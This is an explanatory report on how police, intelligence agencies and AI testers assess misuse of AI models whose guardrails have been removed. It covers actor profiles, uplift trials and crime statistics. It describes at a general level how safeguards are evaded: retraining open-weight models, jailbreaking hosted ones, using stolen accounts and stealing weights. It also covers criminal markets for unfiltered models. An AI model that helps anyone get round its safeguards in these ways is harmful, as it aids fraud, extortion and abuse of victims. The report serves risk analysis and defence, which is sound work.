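# How police and national security agencies assess the risk that criminals and hostile states will misuse AI models with their guardrails removed

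## What a threat assessment is and what it means to remove an AI model's guardrails

A threat assessment is a reasoned judgement of who may cause a harm, how they may do it and how likely it is, made to inform a decision. Police forces and intelligence agencies have long assessed the threat from burglars, terrorist groups and foreign spies, and in recent years they have begun to assess the threat from people who misuse artificial intelligence (AI). Government bodies that test AI models and teams inside the companies that build them now make these assessments too.

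An AI model is a computer program that has learned from vast amounts of text, images and code, and that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks in almost any field. Some of that help could be used to cause harm, so developers fit their models with guardrails, also called safeguards. These are all the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, from the refusals trained into it to the monitoring of customers' accounts. A threat actor, meaning a person, group or state that might deliberately cause harm, has reason to want a model without them. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard University's Belfer Center, AI developers and the British and American government testers now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI help as a credible concern. A threat assessment has to go further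 and estimate how likely such an attack is.

### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

Assessors distinguish between "threat" and "risk", though people use the words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. The glossary that the US Department of Homeland Security wrote for its own analysts sets out the difference (DHS, 2010).

A bicycle locked in a shared courtyard illustrates the terms. The threat is a thief who wants bicycles (intent) and who owns a bolt cutter and knows how to use it (capability). The vulnerability is the cheap lock. The consequence is the loss of the bicycle and a month of bus fares. Risk is the potential for that outcome, considering threat, vulnerability and consequence together. A neighbour who wants the bicycle but could never get through a lock is an adversary in DHS's terms, but not yet a threat, because a threat needs both intent and capability.

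For deliberate harms, analysts usually turn the first two terms into probabilities. Threat becomes the chance that somebody attempts the attack, and vulnerability the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the simplest version the three parts multiply:

expected loss = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × loss

With invented figures, if the chance of an attempted theft this year is 20 percent, the lock fails half the time and the bicycle is worth £500, the expected loss is £50 a year. A lock that fails one time in ten reduces it to £10. A US National Academies committee accepted this three-part breakdown of risk as "philosophically suitable" in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010).

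The multiplication leaves out how the thief responds to the lock. A better lock may deter him, send him to the next bicycle, or lead him to bring a better tool. DHS calls this threat shifting. For the same reason, the glossary warns that estimates of risk "without controls" are a poor approximation for crime and terrorism, because the analyst imagines the protective measures gone but leaves out how intelligent adversaries would respond to their absence. The same warning applies to estimates of what would happen if an AI model had no guardrails. More attempts would succeed, and more people would probably try once they knew that it worked.

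In AI misuse, the threat is the actor, with the capability he already has plus whatever the model adds. The vulnerabilities are in the guardrails and in the eventual target, which might be a hospital's computer network. An actor who gets past the guardrails still has to break into the network, so assessing only the guardrails isn't enough to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

### The layers of guardrails, and what survives publication

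An AI model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can watch, limit or cut off its use. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats publication as the critical boundary. Until then, a developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down, but afterwards it can do none of these things to the copies that other people hold.

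| Guardrail | How it works | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | The developer keeps dangerous material out of what the model learns | Survives best, since a user must teach the model what it never learned |
| Trained refusals | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Travel with the weights, but further training can undo them |
| Filters on input and output | Separate software blocks dangerous questions and answers | Depend on the user, who can leave them out |
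| Checks on users | The provider asks who the customer is, and may vet them | Lost |
| Monitoring of accounts | The provider looks for signs of misuse and closes accounts | Lost |

Developers stack these layers because each of them can fail. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) noted that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, which works out at roughly 7 percent per attempt if the attempts are independent. The tests behind that figure covered models released up to August 2025. They measured prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a user could talk a model into helping with a crime. On a hosted model, failed attempts leave a trail in the provider's records and the provider may close the account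 before one succeeds, but no provider monitors attempts on a downloaded model.

The fullest public treatment of the subject is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. According to the report, safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove because anyone with the weights can retrain the model for harmful work, delete the code that blocks harmful uses, or reverse the earlier safety training, all without oversight. The developer also cannot repair the damage later. A provider that finds a flaw in a hosted model can correct it for every user at once, but people with a downloaded copy may never install the correction. Websites that distribute models can take a dangerous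 one down, which hinders casual users but does little to stop anyone determined to find another copy.

Filtering the training data is the partial exception. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences that developers added after training. Filtering seems to work better for a broad field of knowledge than for a narrow behaviour, and the model may lose useful abilities in the same field. Some defences lie outside the model, so they still work if someone changes the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whatever software the customer used.

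### Routes to an unguarded model

"Removing the guardrails" covers several different acts. An actor can end up with the use of an unguarded model, or something close to one, in five ways:

- Alter an open-weight model, or obtain one that somebody else has altered. ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* describes criminals who build or adapt language models without the usual filters and sell access to them on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software.
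- Deceive a hosted model, usually by disguising the request. This is what "jailbreaking" means. The guardrails stay where they are, and the actor gets past them for an answer or a session.
- Use somebody else's account, or the digital key that lets a company's software call the model. Refusals and filters still operate, but the provider sees the wrong person's name. The theft matters more if the real owner is a vetted customer with a less restricted version.
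- Steal the weights of a closed model. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A successful thief would hold a more capable model than the open-weight ones, on average, and could strip it in the same way.
- Train a model of one's own, with no guardrails in the first place. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged, in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, that in the near term only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to get the full potential out of AI in advanced cyber operations. Most other groups, it expected, would use or repurpose models that already existed.

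An actor who alters, steals or trains a model has a private copy. Someone who uses deceptive prompts on a hosted model, or uses another person's account, still relies on the provider's computers and may lose access. Which route an actor takes depends on their resources and the harm they intend.

Bengio and colleagues think that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. This judgement is reasonable, but it rests on an argument about skill and motive rather than a count of users. It also fits the people who alter models better than the people who use the altered versions, because one skilled seller can serve many unskilled buyers. The NCSC expected skilled cyber criminals to get around the safeguards on available models and then offer AI tools "as a service" to novices. Once such a market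 exists, a buyer needs a motive and some money, but not the skill to remove safeguards.

How much an open-weight model can do without its guardrails depends on how far it trails the best closed models. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year on prominent tests, and Zhang cites an estimate of six months to a year. If these estimates are right, models that match today's best closed ones will be available to download and alter within about a year.

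### Uplift and marginal risk

Assessors ask about uplift, which is how much better, faster or more widely an actor can do something with an AI model than without it. A frightening answer from a model without guardrails does not by itself show uplift, because the actor might have found the same information in a library. The direct way to measure uplift is an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have the model with similar people who do not, and who might have only an ordinary internet search. Evaluation practice is not yet settled, and NIST, the US government's standards institute, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

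Marginal risk is the risk that one model's release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. It can differ from uplift. Suppose a new open-weight model makes a novice far more able than a search engine would, but an equally good model has been free to download for six months. The new model's uplift is large, but its marginal risk is close to zero.

A similar case arose in August 2025, when OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models. According to Zhang, OpenAI's own testing found that the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on practical troubleshooting in biology, and that the leading open-weight models from two Chinese companies did about as well. Judged by that test alone, the release changed little, but OpenAI concluded that it could add some biological capability beyond what was already available.

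Bengio and colleagues point out that when decisions are based on marginal risk, a series of small increases can add up to a large one, even if each looked acceptable when somebody approved it. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 5 percent together raise it by 63 percent. Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, so assessors who disagree about what was already available will disagree about what a release added.

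### Who writes the assessments, and what each can see

Police bodies see crimes, victims and criminal marketplaces. Europol, the European Union's police agency, publishes a regular assessment of organised crime on the internet, most recently *The evolving threat landscape* (2026). It came out on 28 April 2026 and, according to Riehle in *IOCTA 2026*, analyses developments in 2025, so its oldest material was well over a year old by the end of 2026. A technical report on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which Europol (2026) prepared from the operational experience of police forces, illustrates the raw evidence, such as dark-web discussion boards, their membership and the number of views each topic attracts. These counts measure interest, and analysts have to work out separately how much offending lies behind them. In the United States, the FBI, which is also a domestic intelligence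 service, does similar work with victims' complaints, its own investigations and the devices it seizes.

Intelligence and cyber agencies can sometimes see plans before there is a victim. The NCSC, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Outside readers cannot check the classified intelligence.

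Government testers have access to the model itself. In the UK, they work at the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents from 2025 and 2026 call it CAISI. Its job is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on cyber attacks, biology and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give it models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did, and that it had completed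 more than 40 assessments by then. Developers often hand over versions with the guardrails reduced or removed so that testers can measure the model's underlying capabilities, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

A test of this kind measures a model's capability but not anyone's intent. To bring in people who know about threat actors, the American centre runs a taskforce whose members include experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Security Agency, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

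Threat teams at AI companies can observe misuse most closely as it happens, because they can examine the accounts and conversations on their own hosted models. They see little of what a customer does elsewhere, and some misuse is hard to recognise even in a full record of the conversation. Bengio and colleagues observe that the companies also lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold.

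When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, its developer receives no record of the use. Police may find the model on a computer they have seized, and an intelligence agency may learn of it from an informant or an intercepted message. A government tester can download the same model and measure what it could do, but won't learn from this who else has a copy.

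## Defining the actor, the harm and the access being assessed

A tester who has downloaded a model still has to specify who might misuse it before assessing the risk, because somebody could do harm with almost any capable model. A model that writes fluent Portuguese is very useful to a fraud gang looking for victims in Brazil, but adds little for an intelligence service that already employs Portuguese speakers.

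An assessor defines the actor, the harm and the access before testing anything. The harm has to be specific enough that an observer could tell whether it had happened, such as "locks a small company's files and collects a ransom" rather than "cyber crime". Access means the route by which the actor reaches the model, such as a hosted model with working guardrails or a private copy without them. Access needs its own entry in the assessment because even an unskilled actor can pay to use a model whose guardrails have been removed.

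A risk assessment for one type of actor doesn't carry over to another. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. That warning concerned governments with laboratories and staff, and it doesn't show what a lone extremist could do with the same model. Tests that assume different actors are also hard to compare. If one laboratory assumes undergraduates and another assumes professional chemists, both may report on "chemical weapons risk" while each is, in Zhang's phrase, "measuring a delta against a different zero". Estimates of marginal risk depend on such comparisons.

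### Six attributes of a threat actor

Zhang proposes a classification scheme with six attributes and 29 tiers to make the imagined actor explicit. An assessor picks one tier for each attribute, or a range if unsure, and the six choices form a profile of the actor. Zhang drew the attributes from earlier research on terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and computer security. His paper is a master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

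| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Basic: prompts an existing service | Intermediate: runs their own copy of a model | Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models | Expert: alters the weights | Pioneer: goes beyond what the field thought possible |
| Domain knowledge | Uninformed: knows nothing relevant | Aware: knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Educated: can plan an approach | Skilled: works and solves problems alone | Authoritative: has intuitive mastery |
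| Organisation | Siloed: one to four people who do everything | Group: about 4–12, informal leader | Specialised: 12–30, defined roles | Structured: 30–100, central command | Institutional: 100 or more, lasting institutional memory |
| Infrastructure | General: what anyone can buy or download | Privileged: restricted resources that others control | Dedicated: their own purpose-built facilities | Extensive: large, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
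| Money | Minimal: under $1,000 | Low: $1,000–50,000 | Moderate: $50,000–1 million | High: $1–10 million | Substantial: over $10 million |
| Time | Impulsive: under a day | Expedient: a day to a week | Deliberate: a week to a month | Sustained: one to six months | Enduring: over six months |

The knowledge tiers rest partly on the idea of tacit knowledge, practical skill that people acquire by doing the work and can't fully learn from a text. Zhang cites research on past weapons programmes that were held back by a lack of this skill. Infrastructure covers what the actor already has, while money covers what they could still buy. A researcher who shares a university laboratory counts as Privileged because the university can withdraw access, while a group with its own laboratory counts as Dedicated.

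Zhang based the money tiers on what past attackers spent, in 2026 dollars. The stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010 cost at most about $75, the attacks of 11 September 2001 about $900,000, and the nerve-agent programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. Few very expensive operations are on record, so he treats the top tier as preliminary.

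The time tiers have a weaker basis. For physical attacks, Zhang used a set of 1,360 American terrorism cases, of which only 272 had usable dates. About 5 percent of those involved less than a day of planning, and one in five took no more than ten days. For cyber attacks, he used the time intruders spent inside a network before being detected, a median of 14 days in 2025. The terrorism figures measure preparation, while the cyber figure measures the attack itself and depends partly on how alert the victim was. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and uses both only as rough guides.

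None of the six attributes covers intent. A patient, wealthy expert with no wish to hurt anybody would score near the top on several of them, so a profile describes only an actor's capability. Assessors have to judge intent, the other half of the threat, separately.

### How AI developers describe the actors they fear

Zhang also reviewed the frontier safety policies of the twelve developers that had published them by 21 April 2026. Companies use these policies to state which dangerous capabilities they will test their models for and what they will do if they find them. He extracted every passage that describes a threat actor in connection with cyber attacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

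Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, came closest to a full profile of an attacker: a malicious person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to spend and $1 million of computing power. Amazon described its cyber attacker as "moderately skilled", meaning an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. Microsoft tied "expert" to a PhD in a related field but left "low-skilled" undefined. Google DeepMind wrote of "low to medium resourced actors" without giving a sum, and OpenAI in places used only labels such as "terrorists" and "professional hackers". Anthropic described several actors for weapons but none for cyber attacks, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor.

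A tester can recruit the kind of undergraduate Magic describes and limit their time and budget, but has to guess what "medium resourced" means, and the next tester will probably guess differently. Zhang also found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, which cannot correct a mistake after release, have largely published no such descriptions, though they may have private ones.

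Two newer documents are more specific in places. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from July) has a threshold for models that would let a "well-resourced team" develop novel chemical or biological weapons without recruiting one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists. Its example is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international universities. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a threshold for helping novices with known biological or chemical threats, measured against the tools of 2021. Its middle tier for cyber attacks concerns uplift to "small organizations" but does not specify a number of people, a budget or a time limit.

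The vagueness extends beyond actors to how much risk companies would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" that outsiders can't measure. The scores cover only commitments published in earlier versions of the policies, so a company would get no credit for careful internal profiles.

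### RAND's single scale, and records of past attacks

RAND, an American research organisation, developed an older and simpler scale for a study of how AI companies could protect their model weights from theft (RAND, 2024). Its five tiers run from OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tiers to the theft of the know-how behind the models.

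| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing in place |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
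| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each tier includes the capacities of those below it. This suits someone who is designing security measures and needs to know how capable an attacker to plan for, and Google has used RAND's work in that way. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a new security standard for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the standard takes RAND's second security level and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government.

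A single scale works less well for misuse. A graduate microbiologist with a university laboratory and almost no money, for example, has no natural place on it. RAND acknowledges that it reduced several factors to one, and the same problem appears at OC3, where it groups insiders, who have few resources but a great deal of access, with hacking syndicates. But RAND's scale distinguishes better between actors at the very top than Zhang's scheme, which puts Aum Shinrikyo's $69 million and a billion-dollar state operation in the same money tier.

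Computer security specialists have established ways of describing attackers by their behaviour. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of techniques drawn from real incidents. Both are useful for investigating an attack or rehearsing a defence. But before a model is released, as Zhang argues, the assessor has to reason about people who haven't acted yet, some of whom may have held back only because they lacked the help the model would give.

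The records also leave out much of what the strongest attackers do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A forecast based on public incidents would therefore underestimate the most capable actors as well as miss newcomers.

### One model, three actors

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that is good at programming and languages. Three imaginary actors are interested in it: an untrained man who wants to extort money from a local firm, a gang of twenty that defrauds people of their savings, and an intelligence service that wants lasting, undetected access to a foreign telephone network. Zhang designed his taxonomy for cyber attacks and weapons, so fraud does not fit it perfectly, but the six questions still apply.

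| | Lone novice | Fraud gang | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Locks one small firm's files for ransom | Defrauds many savers | Spies on a telephone network |
| Access | An altered copy that a seller hosts | An altered copy on rented computers | A copy that it has retrained itself |
| Technical sophistication | Basic | Advanced | Expert to Pioneer |
| Domain knowledge | Uninformed | Skilled, in fraud | Authoritative |
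| Organisation | Siloed | Specialised | Institutional |
| Infrastructure | General | Privileged: a source inside a bank | Extensive |
| Money | Minimal | Moderate | Substantial |
| Time | Deliberate | Sustained | Enduring |

To assess what a novice could do, the assessor needs human participants with no security training. The assessor gives them an ordinary laptop, the altered model and less than $1,000, then counts how many complete the whole attack on a practice network within a month and compares them with a similar group working without the model. This comparison is called an uplift trial. If specialists write the prompts instead, they will recover from errors that would have stopped a novice, so the result will be too high. As Zhang points out, participants may spend the first moments of a test finding their way around an unfamiliar environment, so a short test may understate what a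 novice could do in a month.

The gang already knows how to deceive people, so testing whether the model can write a convincing message would measure very little. The model might, however, let the gang deceive more people at once. A suitable test would give the model to people who start from a working script, divide the roles among themselves and work over many sessions. The assessor would record how many conversations each person can keep going, in which languages and at what cost, and should compare the results with those from the gang's present tools, which probably include an older model.

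The test for the state service needs experts, who retrain the model, connect it to professional software and try it against well-defended practice systems. It also needs a large computing budget, because the budget alone can reverse a result. Suppose the model finds a usable flaw in 2 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. An actor with the budget for five attempts has about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, and one with the budget for a hundred has about an 87 percent chance. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which success on cyber tasks rose with the computing budget, which meant that earlier tests with smaller budgets had understated what attackers could do with a model's help.

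No tester can reproduce the work of an intelligence service with hundreds of specialists and years to spend, so a test result shows only the minimum that the service could get from a model. OpenAI treats any one-time capability test as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may later draw out more. A high score wouldn't by itself show that the model adds much risk, since the service may already have one just as good.

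### False precision, and actors who climb the tiers

A profile can look more exact than it is. Assessors can test only a handful of the 12,500 combinations that the six attributes allow, and they may be tempted to choose the ones that are easiest to recruit for. The tiers are also hard to apply consistently. In his own examples, Zhang grades a radicalised graduate researcher as Intermediate in technical sophistication, the tier for people who run their own models, although the researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces. He also grades a criminal group with rented infrastructure as Dedicated, a tier that he defines by ownership. Both grades look a tier too high, and if the scheme's designer can make such mistakes, two laboratories working separately will make them too.

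The slips are a reason not to treat a profile as a measurement, but they matter less when it is used as a stated assumption. A reader who sees "Dedicated" next to "rented" can object, whereas "moderately capable group" is too vague to dispute. A sensible precaution is to repeat the test one tier higher and one tier lower on the attribute the assessor is least sure of, and to report whether the answer changes.

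A harder problem is that the model itself can move an actor up the tiers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, relatively unsophisticated criminals have begun to hack profitably with AI, and some develop and sell AI-generated ransomware. A profile written before they used AI would have ranked their knowledge near the bottom. AI companies' case reports likewise suggest that the sophistication of an attack no longer identifies the attacker.

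Zhang partly allows for this. He defines domain knowledge as what the actor has without AI, and he includes very short time tiers because AI may speed up preparation. He doesn't say that technical sophistication should also be assessed without AI, although a model that writes software can help its user run and adapt other models. AI may change an actor's organisation just as much, if a few people with AI agents can do work that once took a dozen. It probably changes infrastructure least, since a model's answers can't give its user a laboratory.

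The profile should therefore describe the actor on the day before they get the model, and the test should let participants progress beyond that level. If an evaluator stops a "Basic" participant from building an automated workflow because Basic actors don't build them, the test can't show whether the model would have enabled them to do so. With an open-weight model, the starting point also changes over time, because a person who downloads the weights next year will probably have better AI tools to use alongside them than anyone had on the day of release.

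## What police and intelligence agencies report

Assessors need evidence that the actors in their profiles exist and use AI, and they get much of it from police forces and intelligence agencies. Public reporting covers criminals more fully than states, because fraud and extortion lead to complaints from victims and leave computers that police can seize, while successful spying does not.

Most of the reporting covers all kinds of AI, so the same total can include a fraudster who clones a voice with an ordinary commercial service and a gang that runs an altered model on its own computers. Few published findings concern guardrails directly, and for those it matters whether the agency saw the misuse in its own cases, learned of it from a company or only expects it to happen.

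### Europol on criminal language models and fraud

Europol's 2026 assessment of internet crime draws mainly on intelligence from major investigations the agency supported in 2025. Europol's specialists add their own knowledge and information from outside reports and open sources. The material is mostly qualitative, so the assessment describes how criminals work in some detail but gives no total for crimes involving AI.

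Europol calls the dark web an important hub for language models without the usual filters, and says models can also be tailored to particular criminal trades. Its source on this market is a November 2025 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, not a Europol investigation. In its chapter on fraud, Europol credits "industry intelligence" for the finding that criminals frequently rely on public models that they have jailbroken. Both of its main statements about evaded guardrails are therefore based on information from companies. Security companies watch criminal forums closely and are often the first to see new products there, but they also sell protection against those products.

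Europol presents the criminals' reliance on public models as a weakness. This is true of hosted chatbots but not of downloaded open-weight models. Europol does not specify which it means, so an assessor cannot tell from this whether account monitoring would stop these criminals.

Europol also does not estimate how many people sell or buy such models. Counting advertisements would not give a reliable figure, because dark-web sellers often cheat their customers. Europol describes sudden closures, in which administrators disappear with users' money, as endemic on specialised marketplaces. Someone advertising an "unfiltered" model could likewise take the payment and deliver nothing, or resell access to an ordinary chatbot. An advertisement is evidence that the seller expects demand, but investigators need a test purchase, a seized server or the seller's records to learn whether the product works.

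Novices can already carry out ransomware attacks without AI. Public ransomware services let almost anyone sign up and use ready-made tools in return for a share of each ransom. Europol puts the price of access to one of them, LockBit 5.0, at about $500, which a lone novice with less than $1,000 could afford. An uplift trial would therefore overstate what an unguarded model adds if it compared the model's users with complete beginners who had no such service. AI seems to matter more to the suppliers. Europol reports that operators use AI tools to assemble new ransomware from leaked code, and that some services add AI functions to attract customers.

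Europol treats AI as an established tool in fraud. Criminal networks use it to write call-centre scripts, help with programming and impersonate bank helpdesks or police officers more convincingly. Voice bots call large numbers of people and pass likely victims to human operators. This is consistent with the earlier profile of a fraud gang, but Europol doesn't measure how many more victims a call centre reaches with the bots than without them.

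Europol is inconsistent about AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. In the fraud chapter, it calls them a "developing driver" of crime. In the closing outlook, it says cybercriminals "have already begun" to use agents that can run entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement, but it describes no case. Riehle, summarizing the report for the legal journal eucrim, places such automation in the future. Riehle's reading is safer given Europol's published evidence, though AI companies have more direct evidence because they can observe agents on their own systems.

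### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) provides figures that Europol lacks. The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2 percent) as AI-related. These accounted for $893 million in losses, or 4.3 percent of the total.

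The label means that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It can be applied without confirming that the criminal used AI. The total therefore includes reports from victims who wrongly suspected a deepfake and omits cases where the victim never noticed the AI. The label also covers any AI tool, with or without guardrails.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of that type | AI-related losses |
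|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million |
| Technical support fraud | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |
| Malware | 42 | 4.7% | $1.2 million |
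| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | $0 |

The shares probably reflect how visible the AI was as well as how often criminals used it. Investment fraudsters publish fake videos of celebrities and company bosses, which a victim may recognise afterwards. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to send money. Language models are well suited to writing such messages, yet only one complaint in 180 mentions AI, perhaps because a well-written email doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it. A ransomware victim sees locked files and cannot tell whether a model helped with the code. The zero in the last row is also unreliable because some organisations report the attack to the FBI without reporting a loss.

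The FBI believes that the true figures are higher. It points out that investment fraud as a whole cost victims more than $8 billion, compared with $632 million in the complaints that mention AI, and takes this to show that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. The gap alone can't show that, because it would look the same if most of the fraudsters had used no AI. The FBI is probably right that the true figures are higher, but the complaints don't show by how much.

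AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $39,900, nearly double the $20,700 average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, so it doesn't show that AI makes a fraud twice as profitable. Investment fraud, which costs victims far more per complaint than most other types, accounts for 19 percent of AI-related complaints but only 7 percent of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss is about $145,000 when the complaint mentions AI and $118,500 overall, a difference of 22 percent. Even that difference might arise because people who lose more write fuller complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

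HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists AI-related complaints "among the costliest", but the label is not a separate type of crime. About 71 percent of the AI-related losses are already in the total for investment fraud, and $659 million of them also carry the FBI's label for cryptocurrency, so adding the categories together would count the same dollars two or three times. The FBI removes duplicate losses as far as it can, but one person may still account for several complaints. Its breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints.

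These figures cannot yet show a trend. The FBI's three-year comparison for victims over 60 lists AI-related losses only for 2025, when they totaled $352 million, because IC3 did not label cases as AI-related in 2023 or 2024.

### The National Crime Agency's finding of no change

Britain's National Crime Agency judges whether each type of crime has become a greater threat. Its *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) states that technology is "almost certainly" reshaping organised crime at scale. The agency reports that AI is most visible in child sexual abuse imagery and fraud, and that it also assists hacking, money laundering and people smuggling, for example through false documents that defeat identity checks.

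Yet for the year to September 2025 the agency recorded no change in the threat from child sexual abuse, fraud or cybercrime. It judged that the harm from fraud and cybercrime had increased, and attributed the increase for cybercrime to a few very damaging attacks. One, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. But the overall capabilities of cybercriminals had not increased, and the agency saw only "incremental improvements" in malware made with AI. A national survey found a 7.6 percent rise in fraud, which was not statistically significant.

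These findings are compatible with heavy use of AI. A gang that replaces translators and scriptwriters with a model may save money and commit the same number of frauds, and a criminal who would have bought a phishing kit may ask a model for one instead. The agency's scale is also coarse, and its table for 2025 uses only "increase" and "no change". Still, the agency would probably have noticed an increase in capability if unguarded models had turned many novices into competent hackers by late 2025, so its finding is reasonable evidence that this did not happen in Britain. It is weak evidence about 2026, because most of the agency's intelligence dates from 2025 and the models have improved since.

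The National Crime Agency (NCA) considers it "highly likely", which in its usage means roughly 80 to 90 percent, that over the next five years criminal service providers will increasingly let low-skilled offenders use advanced technologies such as AI. The NCSC expects something similar for hacking. Computer Weekly quotes the NCA's head, Graeme Biggar, as saying that the pace of change was "most acute" in cyber crime, although the NCA's table shows no change in the cyber threat for the year.

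### Abuse imagery and altered models

The clearest public evidence of harm from altered models concerns child sexual abuse imagery. The model's output is itself the illegal material, so an offender with a working model needs no further skill or equipment. Hacking advice, by contrast, does no damage until somebody uses it successfully against a target.

Europol reports that offenders often make this material with offline models trained on real abuse imagery, partly to avoid content moderation. Police have also broken up a business run by a 28-year-old man, who sold subscriptions to AI-generated imagery to customers in 29 countries and ran a community of about 1,500 people who exchanged technical advice. Police arrested him in Denmark in 2024, and further operations in 2025 identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests worldwide. The case is an example of one skilled seller serving many buyers,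 though Europol doesn't identify the software he used.

The most detailed counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* includes an image in the main total only if analysts judge it to be AI-generated and realistic enough to pass for a photograph. The analysts classified another 81 AI-generated images as prohibited and left them out of the total. The charity's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) also counts videos, and the results depend heavily on the unit of counting.

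| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
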